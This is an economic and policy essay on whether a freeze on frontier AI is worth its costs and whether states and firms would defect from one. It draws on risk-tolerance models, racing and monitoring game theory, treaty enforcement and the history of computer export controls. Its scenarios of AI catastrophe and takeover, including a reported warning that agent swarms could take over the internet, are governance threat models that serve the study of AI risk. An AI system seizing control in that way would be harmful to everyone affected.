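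Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and *γ* is 2. A permanent ban is then right if AI would only make people richer, because the risk is above the 4.9% limit, but if AI would halve the death rate, the limit rises to 29% and the ban is wrong. The medical benefits therefore matter more than the growth forecasts. An exemption for narrow medical AI would also be unusually valuable, because if specialised models could provide most of the extra years of life, people would have little left to gain from AGI except income.

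Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and Jones calls this a large change. If the medical gain were smaller or slower, the limits would fall back towards the low figures in the second column.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden added it in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that a pause is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider extinction much worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify more caution.

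### How much prevention is worth buying

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. The baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year.

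These results seem too high for a value of life of $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. At that value of life, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 per person. The equations in the March 2025 draft appear to include the cost of one year of spending but the safety gained from all ten.

With all ten years' costs included, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. If the initial risk were 10% instead of 1%, the best amount would be 15.8%. A 10% risk is within the range of the researchers' median answers. The paper's basic arithmetic still holds, and avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. But whether to buy a particular safety measure, including a freeze, depends on how much risk it removes for the money.

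Economists have little evidence about how the losses from a freeze compare with the risk avoided. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works through a scenario in which an AI company first puts all its computing into safety research and then resumes development at the normal pace. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from the company's services over five years. That trade would be well worth making, but the 75% starting risk is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan's main point is that a regulator can't promise both low risk and a short delay without knowing how productive the research is.

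### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

People learn about a dangerous technology partly by waiting, which postpones its benefits, and partly by using it, which may cause irreversible harm. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should balance the two when a company knows more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm it might cause.

In this model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and the company can expand it but never shrink it. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. That rule is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

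To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information. Companies can't go faster than the cap, and one that goes more slowly probably knows something bad, so its caution helps everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon partway through.

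A freeze can be one stage of an adaptive policy, since the right speed may be zero for a while. The result counts against a freeze whose terms stay fixed whatever researchers find. It also supports continuing some testing, because a complete halt stops learning by doing. The MIRI agreement's regular reviews bring it fairly close to an adaptive rule on paper, although its drafters made the limits hard to loosen.

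The proof does not establish how fast AI should advance. The model has one regulator and one company, with no rival country, and how well the cap works depends on what the regulator knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the same kind of rule is still best if waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

### People alive now and people who might live later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached nearly opposite conclusions about delay in two papers, because he counted different people. The earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), counts everyone who might ever live. If humans could settle the nearby galaxies, each second of delay would mean at least ten trillion fewer potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and even over one billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years. On this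 view, a freeze of a few decades would lose very little by comparison.

Bostrom noted even then that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops that view. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, they would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that AI kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

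(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

The 1,400-year figure almost guarantees the answer. If AI added 20 years instead, the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at 33%. The limit would be 20% for ten added years and about 2.4% for one.

The calculation also allows only two choices, launching now or never launching. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting, the best delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without a 3% yearly discount on future years of life.

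| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20%, no discount | Starting risk 20%, 3% discount | Starting risk 50%, no discount | Starting risk 50%, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Discounting favours a longer wait because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but hardly changes the loss from dying soon. With a starting risk of 50% and slow progress, discounting changes the best policy from launching at once to waiting 29 years or for ever. Even in Bostrom's framework, therefore, a freeze lasting decades makes sense for people who think the risk is high and don't greatly value life in the distant future.

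Even where the model favours waiting, the wait ends while the risk is still high. With 10% progress a year and no discounting, it ends when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether the risk started at 20% or 50%. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, and Bostrom's argument suggests that people his age should be in more of a hurry than the young.

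Bostrom emphasises that the model is not a complete moral view and leaves out other important considerations. In many cases he prefers to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because safety researchers will learn fastest once they can study the real system. By this reasoning, a freeze on today's research comes too early. But his plan requires companies to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing.

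He also describes how medical progress could make waiting much less deadly. If a treatment were about to slow ageing by 90%, people could wait 50 years for safer AI and face only about the same risk of death as they now face in less than ten years. Narrow medical AI might produce such a treatment, so a longer freeze could be justified if it exempted that kind of AI.

### Other dangers during a freeze

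A freeze on AI would leave people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that slowing technology can raise the total risk if advanced technology would eventually make the world safer. Aschenbrenner's earlier work describes a "time of perils", in which people can build weapons of mass destruction but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this period.

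The argument depends on separating two kinds of danger, which Gan (2026) calls state risk and step risk in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. State risk builds up over time, like the yearly chance of nuclear war. Step risk comes from each advance, such as training a more powerful model, no matter how slowly developers get there. Delay adds state risk and lowers step risk only if people use the time to make the next advance safer.

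In a 2026 essay on slowing AI, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, roughly estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. At that rate, the risk would total about 2% over a 20-year freeze and nearly 10% over a 100-year freeze. An average person's yearly risk of dying from any cause is about 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, each year of delay would have to cut the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations get.

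Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that for a few years, though maybe not for decades. He criticises supporters of restraint who treat a 1% risk as enough reason to stop, or who want near-certainty before anyone resumes. He argues that past some point, waiting for more safety causes more deaths than it prevents.

Stagnation is a serious problem for a computing freeze that lasts generations, but less so for a narrow AI freeze. The rest of the economy would keep growing under an AI freeze, so governments could still spend more on vaccines and disease monitoring. Superintelligence also might not end the other dangers. Carlsmith expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build before it makes people safer, and an early enough freeze could prevent some of that added risk.

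### Harm from the restraint itself

In the models above, governments start and stop a freeze rationally, and delay is its only downside. Carlsmith supports several years of restraint under those conditions but is much less sure about the real world. His biggest worry is that an international freeze would concentrate power. A regulator inside a country can approve a company's product without owning the technology, as aviation authorities do with planes. Rival countries have no neutral body that both would trust with their secrets. Governments might therefore merge all AI development into one project, or one country might use overwhelming military power to hold the others back.

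Whoever ran such a project could abuse it. But unrestrained development could also concentrate power, as Scher and colleagues argue and Carlsmith accepts, so a freeze could either raise or lower the risk of tyranny. A treaty that only stopped large training runs would probably concentrate less power than one that also set up a shared AI laboratory.

Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states. If the leading companies are in democracies, a freeze gives everyone else time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. He also warns that a badly run freeze could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, and that progress held back for years could arrive all at once, before society had adapted to it.

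None of these harms has a standard monetary value, as deaths do in the value of a statistical life. They count against a freeze that would be barely justified if only income and deaths were considered, though they don't show that a freeze is a mistake. They also give governments a reason to prefer the least intrusive controls that work.

### Which assumptions reverse the verdict

The losses from a 20-year freeze on frontier AI can all be measured in percentage points of the risk of death. These estimates count only the effects on people now alive with 40 years left. If AI would have raised growth to 2.5% and done nothing else, the loss is about 2.5 points. If it would have raised growth to 4.5%, ended other existential risks and immediately halved the death rate, the loss is roughly 21 points after rounding: 11 from lost income, 2 from the other existential risks and about 9 from the deaths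 that AI would have prevented.

People would have received those benefits only if they had survived the arrival of AI, so the loss has to be multiplied by their chance of surviving. The next table compares the result with how much a freeze would lower the risk. It assumes that safety research reduces the remaining risk by a constant percentage each year and that AI development resumes after the freeze.

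| Risk if AI arrives now | Cost if AI brings modest benefits | Cost if AI brings large benefits | Risk removed at 1% progress a year | Risk removed at 10% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 points | 20 points | 0.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 2.3 points | 19 points | 1.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points | 11 points | 9.1 points | 44 points |
| 95% | 0.1 points | 1.1 points | 17 points | 83 points |

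With a starting risk of 5% or 10%, the freeze is worthwhile only if safety research goes well and AI would have brought modest benefits. At 50%, it is worthwhile unless safety research is slow and the benefits would have been large. At 95%, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it is worthwhile in every case shown. But if safety research progressed at 1% a year, the risk would still be about 78% when the freeze ended, so anyone who started at 95% would want to extend the freeze.

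If safety research made no progress, a temporary freeze would remove no risk, and its losses would outweigh its benefits in every row. The gains would also be smaller if the freeze might collapse early. The figures in the large-benefit column are probably somewhat too high, because medical advances wouldn't reach everyone at once and many of the people they saved would be old, with fewer years to gain.

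Counting future generations as Bostrom did in 2003 removes nearly all of these costs. The danger from other existential risks during the freeze remains, at about 2 percentage points multiplied by the chance of surviving AI. A freeze would then be worthwhile in most of the cases in the table, even if AI would have made everyone now alive much richer and healthier. With a starting risk of 10% and 1% progress a year, the freeze's benefit and cost would be about equal, at 1.8 percentage points each.

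## Whether the costs would drive states and firms to defect

A freeze that collapsed after a few years would impose heavy costs without removing much risk. The costs could also cause the collapse, because the more valuable the forbidden AI is, the more a government or company gains by building it while others hold back, which game theorists call defection.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought defection was inevitable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he wrote that work on superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large advantages in business, war and even art that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

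Vinge assumed that reaching AGI first would be an advantage, but in the same essay he named human extinction as a possible result, which would leave the winner with nothing. Whether a government defects depends on how it weighs the advantage against the danger, and on its chances of getting away with it.

### When defection pays

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build what the freeze forbids. It gains *b* if the project succeeds and loses *D* if the project causes a catastrophe, which it thinks has probability *r*. Other countries have a chance *q* of catching it in time to stop the project, and if they do, they impose a penalty *s*. The government defects if

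(1 − q) × [(1 − r)b − rD] > q × s

The part in square brackets is what the project is worth if nobody stops it. Take *b* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and *s* = 10, in arbitrary units. If the government puts the risk at 1%, the project is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so it complies even if nobody would ever catch it. If it puts the risk at 0.1%, the project is worth 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, and it complies only if

q > 8.99 / (8.99 + 10) ≈ 47%

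Without inspections, a government complies when *r* is above b/(b + D), which is just under 1% here. The AI researchers in the survey Jones cites gave median answers of 5% or 10%, which would be more than enough, so the government doesn't have to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster is nearly certain.

This reassuring result assumes that a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as success is good, but Jones's calculations imply a much lower ratio. If *γ* is 2, Americans should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, which makes *D* only about 19 times *b*. A government that put the risk at 1% would then want to defect, and would comply only if *q* was above 44%. Medical benefits weaken the case for a freeze and also give each government more reason to defect from one. If AI would also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk is 29% and *D* is about 2.4 times *b*. Even a government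 that put the risk at 10% would then have to face a 40% chance of detection before it complied.

Governments will also disagree about *r*, and one optimist may be enough to break the freeze. Suppose ten countries can build dangerous AI, and each has an independent 5% chance per decade of getting a leader who thinks it is safe. The chance that at least one country gets such a leader in a given decade is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Only inspections and penalties would restrain that leader.

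### If a government expects its rivals to cheat

So far the government has assumed that everyone else is complying. If it expects a rival to defect anyway, it can no longer keep things as they are by staying out. Suppose that falling behind the rival would cost it *L*. Its own project is then worth

(1 − r)b − rD + L

With *L* = 10 and a risk of 1%, the value rises from −0.1 to 9.9. A government that would have complied without inspections now complies only if its chance of being caught is at least about 50%.

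That calculation assumes that the government's project adds a separate 1% risk to the one its rival's project already poses. If both projects would have the same fatal flaw, the second adds no danger. Abstaining then wouldn't make the government safer, so joining the race is the better choice unless disaster is certain.

Either full compliance or a race can be stable for the same governments with the same fears, depending on what each expects the others to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so trust makes no difference.

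Writers disagree about which game-theory model fits AI. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other, and the prospect of decisive new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that framing. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him.

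In the simple model, whether governments defect depends on *r*, the risk they assign. With the original numbers and no inspections, governments that put the risk at 0.1% are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only inspections and penalties can keep them from defecting. Governments that put it at 1% mostly need assurance that their rivals are complying. Better evidence of danger could therefore change what a treaty has to do, as well as how many countries sign it.

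### Why racing developers neglect safety

If a freeze broke down, the danger would depend on how carefully the competing teams behaved. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. Teams also differ in enmity, *e*, which is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

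If the teams know one another's skill, the leader can afford a safety level of only

Δ / e

where Δ is its lead in skill over the next team. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety level and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the winning AI is safe only 30% of the time. If enmity falls by half, that rises to 60%. As the lead shrinks to nothing, so does the safety level.

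Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger. Better information can too, because teams that know they are almost level have reason to drop nearly all caution. Inspections under a freeze would help deter cheating, but they could also show each country how close its rivals were, and so make the race more reckless if the freeze failed.

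*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of the prize and still be exposed to the risk from its rivals' AI.

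This result supports Vinge's pessimism, because it means companies can race towards something they all expect to regret. But it also makes outside intervention more promising than he allowed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Limits on resources always delay AGI in their model, but whether they also make it safer depends on market size.

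### How the temptation grows

The gain from defecting would probably rise during a long freeze. If better AI would have raised growth from 2% to 4.5%, income without the freeze would be 27% higher after ten years and 62% higher after twenty. A defector couldn't recover all of that at once, but suppose *b* rises in proportion, from 10 in year ten to 23 in year twenty. With the other numbers unchanged, a government that puts the risk at 1% would comply without inspections in year ten, but in year twenty only if its chance of being caught was above 56%.

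Political pressure to defect may be weaker than these figures suggest, because voters hardly miss growth that never happened. But they would notice if a country outside the freeze started to pull ahead.

Breaking the ban would get cheaper and harder to detect as chips and methods improved. Barnett adds that governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Even if nearly all AI computing power remained in large, visible sites, the rest could grow enough for a dangerous training run. He thinks the spread of hardware is difficult to reverse and progress in methods almost impossible.

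In the original example, a government that put the risk at 0.1% would switch from complying to defecting if the chance of detection fell from 50% to 40%. Barnett warns that governments may not notice when they pass such a point, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many.

He also expects societies to come to depend on AI as it spreads through business, the armed forces and private life, including as companions. Restraint would then have more obvious immediate costs, and voters might oppose it. In the model, dependence raises *b*, but it can also raise *s*, because a country whose banks and hospitals ran on AI would suffer badly if others cut off its supply of chips or services.

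How inspectors check compliance affects how long a freeze lasts. Switching off chips that inspectors can't monitor would remove the benefits of existing models as well as future ones, which would make leaving the freeze much more attractive.

### How long monitoring could deter cheating

Detecting cheating is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If one side discovers that the other is cheating, it can restart its own programme, but it must do so before it loses its position.

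A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. This is twice its lag, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that started cheating after one year would need only 8.6 months, and one that started after two years only 5.7. The time to respond therefore shrinks even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

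In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection in time reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

With 12 months to respond, inspectors could reach that chance even if they took 31 months on average to discover a secret project. With less time they have to work faster, which costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. At Gan's assumed cost, enough monitoring is worth paying for only while the two countries have at least 6.9 months to respond, and the response time falls below that in month 19.

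| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause is left for cheating to succeed |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
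| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. In his example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader but still finish second once the leader restarted. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Even so, the example is a problem for plans that last longer, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

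The result also depends on compute growing during the pause. If the two countries' research capacity stopped growing, the follower would always need about a year to catch up, and the pause could hold indefinitely in Gan's example. Stopping chip production would therefore make a freeze more stable but also more expensive. The MIRI agreement's optional cap on yearly chip output is a cheaper compromise that would slow the growth of compute without stopping it. Better methods could still shorten the time the follower needs to catch up, which gives governments another reason to restrict research.

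In this model, a strong belief in the danger can make a pause harder to enforce. Gan repeats the calculation using the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, the risk from a race falls enough to make the threat credible. At the original monitoring cost, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

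A treaty can avoid this difficulty by punishing cheats in ways that don't involve building dangerous AI.

### Sharing safe AI and punishing cheats

In a LessWrong post, the MIRI team says that members of its agreement would first impose sanctions on a country that refused to join and was moving towards superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members would attack the country's project with cyberweapons, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A country that withdrew would remain subject to these measures if it raced. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This argument is more plausible if enforcement means sabotage than if it means restarting a race, since sabotage removes the danger instead of adding to it.

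MIRI's proposal would also reward countries for joining. Members could use the coalition's supervised computers for beneficial AI, and richer members would share the cost of monitoring with poorer ones. Countries outside the coalition would face bans on their AI services, so that firms with lax safety standards couldn't undercut firms that followed the rules.

The next table shows how much these measures could help with a government that puts the risk at 0.1%. It assumes that safe AI provides 6 of the 10 units the government could gain by defecting, and that the coalition withdraws access from governments that cheat.

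| Policy | Gain from defecting | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, modest sanctions | 10 | 10 | 47% |
| Shared access to safe AI, modest sanctions | 4 | 16 | 16% |
| No sharing, sanctions ten times as severe | 10 | 100 | 8% |
| Shared access and severe sanctions | 4 | 106 | 3% |

Sharing the benefits of AI discourages defection, because a country that already has most of them gains less by cheating and loses more if others catch it. Exemptions for narrow medical AI therefore help hold a freeze together as well as save lives. They would also lower the cost of the freeze, whereas sanctions are expensive for the countries that impose them.

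Outsiders would find it hard to build their own hardware. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company sell most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips use. MIRI expects that outsiders cut off from this supply chain would gradually lose their computing power as old chips wore out.

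Researchers are easier to move than chip factories, and even a few who emigrate could greatly help a country outside the agreement. MIRI proposes that member countries make it illegal for their citizens to do banned research anywhere, discourage experts from travelling to countries that refuse to cooperate, and pay for experts to move into safer work.

All these measures work best against small and medium-sized countries that trade heavily with the United States or China. They are much weaker if one of those two defects, because nobody could cut China off from trade or seize American data centres without serious losses. MIRI concedes that a country which thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may race to build it. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race as well.

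MIRI's more basic reply is that nobody can win such a race, so a government that shared its view of the danger would not want to defect. The simple model supports this reply, because when *r* is high enough, the project has negative value and neither inspections nor penalties are needed.

But a government can cheat without building superintelligence. It might train a model somewhat above the limit, confident that it would be safe. Suppose this model is worth 1 instead of 10 and has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the penalty also falls from 10 to 1, other countries still need a 47% chance of catching the government to deter it, the same as for a project ten times as valuable and dangerous. If the penalty stays at 10, they need only about 8%. A treaty should therefore punish small violations severely, although governments are usually reluctant to start a diplomatic crisis over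 a minor one.

A shared belief in the danger is also hard to maintain. If a freeze works, there will be no new models to frighten anyone, and leaders who take office decades later may wonder whether the risk was ever real.

### Whether companies would hold back

Companies face many of the same incentives as states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for all three together, they take 69 months, with a 6% risk.

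One company can't achieve much of this alone. If it slowed to the common pace, the other two would cut research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk would fall to 57%, but that reduction is only 27% of what the common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. With a fourth company in the race, the risk would rise to 81%.

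Because Gan set the strength of the competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, the model is not proof that real companies behave this way. The 75% figure is again the AI Futures Project's judgment. If racing carried a 25% risk, the common rule would still lower it to about 4%.

The heads of the real companies made much the same case in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). A few days later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and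 Elon Musk of xAI agreed. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that, in theory, any of these AI companies could have slowed down at any time. They asked to do it together, as one would expect if each feared losing ground by acting alone. Their joint request counts against the view that companies will always race whatever their rivals do.

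But firms give up little by asking for a joint slowdown. Anthropic promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators could make cheating easier to detect, but they don't limit anyone's speed. OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave something up.

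EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that the leading AI companies have self-interested motives for wanting a pause. It could help them head off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, and let them concentrate on earning back what they had spent. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could also hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. Companies that profit from a freeze have less reason to break it, but their support could disappear if it stopped favouring them.

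The first formal result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits but doesn't address the speed of development. It is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

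Amodei proposed that governments set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which is milder than a freeze. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. In the defection model, a speed limit keeps *b* small, so weaker monitoring might be enough to enforce it. It would also cost less than a freeze, but it would only delay dangerous AI.

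Governments can restrain companies more easily than they can restrain one another, because they can fine companies, search their offices and imprison their executives. A government that wants a freeze can probably stop its own companies from breaking it. The greater danger is that companies will persuade it to change its mind. President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own models to sway the public. Their incentive to lobby would be strongest where the freeze cost them the most.

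## What past controls on computing cost and whether they lasted

Western governments have restricted computer exports for most of the history of computing, so there is a long record of what such controls cost and how buyers got around them. That record is an imperfect guide to a freeze, because export controls keep a technology from rivals while the countries that make it keep using and improving it, whereas a freeze would stop progress in those countries too. But both depend on governments accepting losses to their own companies, and past controls are some evidence of how long governments will do that.

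### Computer sales to the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to keep useful technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Members agreed on a list of goods and could block one another's exports. CoCom lasted 45 years, until 1994, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives disagreement over which countries to target as one reason it ended.

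*An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a 1987 report by a National Academies panel, includes a consultant's estimate that the controls directly cost the United States $9.3 billion in 1985. Companies lost $5.9 billion in sales to other Western countries and $1.4 billion in sales to the Soviet bloc. Paperwork, reduced research spending, refused licences and lower profits at foreign subsidiaries cost about half a billion dollars each. Including indirect effects, the estimated total was about $17 billion of output, or roughly 0.4% of the American economy, and nearly 200,000 jobs.

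The calculation compares the actual rules with a world in which every CoCom country ran the same system. It therefore measures only the cost of being stricter than one's allies, not the cost of the controls they all shared. The panel offered the figures as a frame of reference and did not base its findings on them.

Nearly two-thirds of the loss was in trade between friendly countries, which nobody wanted to stop. Computing had spread into so many products that about 40% of American manufactured exports needed a licence. One company spent 910 days getting permission to sell a $450,000 nuclear magnetic resonance machine to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The machine needed a licence only because it contained microprocessors and disk drives that factories in several countries made by the million. Meanwhile, a German competitor sold several similar machines to Soviet-bloc customers.

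Analytic instruments provide better evidence than the overall total because the rules changed twice in one year. In April 1984 the government stopped requiring licences for about half the controlled categories of instruments, and eight months later it reimposed controls on many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates and foreign demand, the panel found that exports rose 7% above their expected level after the first change and fell 12% below it after the second.

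Small exporters' applications took 25% longer than those of large exporters, and officials were two and a half times as likely to refuse them.

The CoCom controls slowed the Soviet Union's acquisition of technology but did not stop it. Intelligence agencies estimated that it paid at least double the market price for technology it obtained illegally, and documents acquired by French intelligence suggest that it met only about a third of its needs each year. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, outsiders could see how far behind its technology was, and McLoughlin and Fergusson take this as a sign that CoCom had worked. But central planning had also held Soviet industry back, and nobody has separated the two effects.

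The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* was more favorable to the controls than press coverage suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that they had not significantly improved American security, but the National Academies report calls controls an appropriate policy if allies apply them together. Most of its criticisms concern rules that were too broad or that only Americans had to follow.

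CoCom aimed to keep the West ahead, so it could count as a success even though the Soviet Union got a third of what it wanted. A freeze that let through the same share would fail, because a country that got a third of the chips it wanted might still have enough for one dangerous training run.

### A speed limit that rose a thousandfold

The United States also required a licence to export computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 this limit depended on the destination, and the table shows the one for countries such as Russia, China and India. Its figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from two reports by GAO, the audit office of Congress: *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

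| Date | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian limit compared with 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 8 times |
| 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 36 times |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 63 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 144 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 436 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 974 times |

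Ordinary computers soon overtook the early limits. By 2004 a new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, fast enough to count as a controlled supercomputer in 1994. But the limit in 2004 was at least 15 times a desktop's speed, so the last increases went well beyond what was needed to keep up with home computers.

The computer industry pushed for higher limits. The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. Companies told officials that powerful new servers would reach the market in large numbers early that year, and that foreign competitors would take the sales if the limit stayed the same. The president's report to Congress named ten companies as makers of these servers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was producing them.

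Actual losses seem to have been small. GAO's 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, reported that American manufacturers knew of no sales lost to foreign competitors in the restricted countries. Companies still won higher limits by predicting losses. Under an AI freeze, they could predict much larger losses, and nobody could check those predictions without building the forbidden models.

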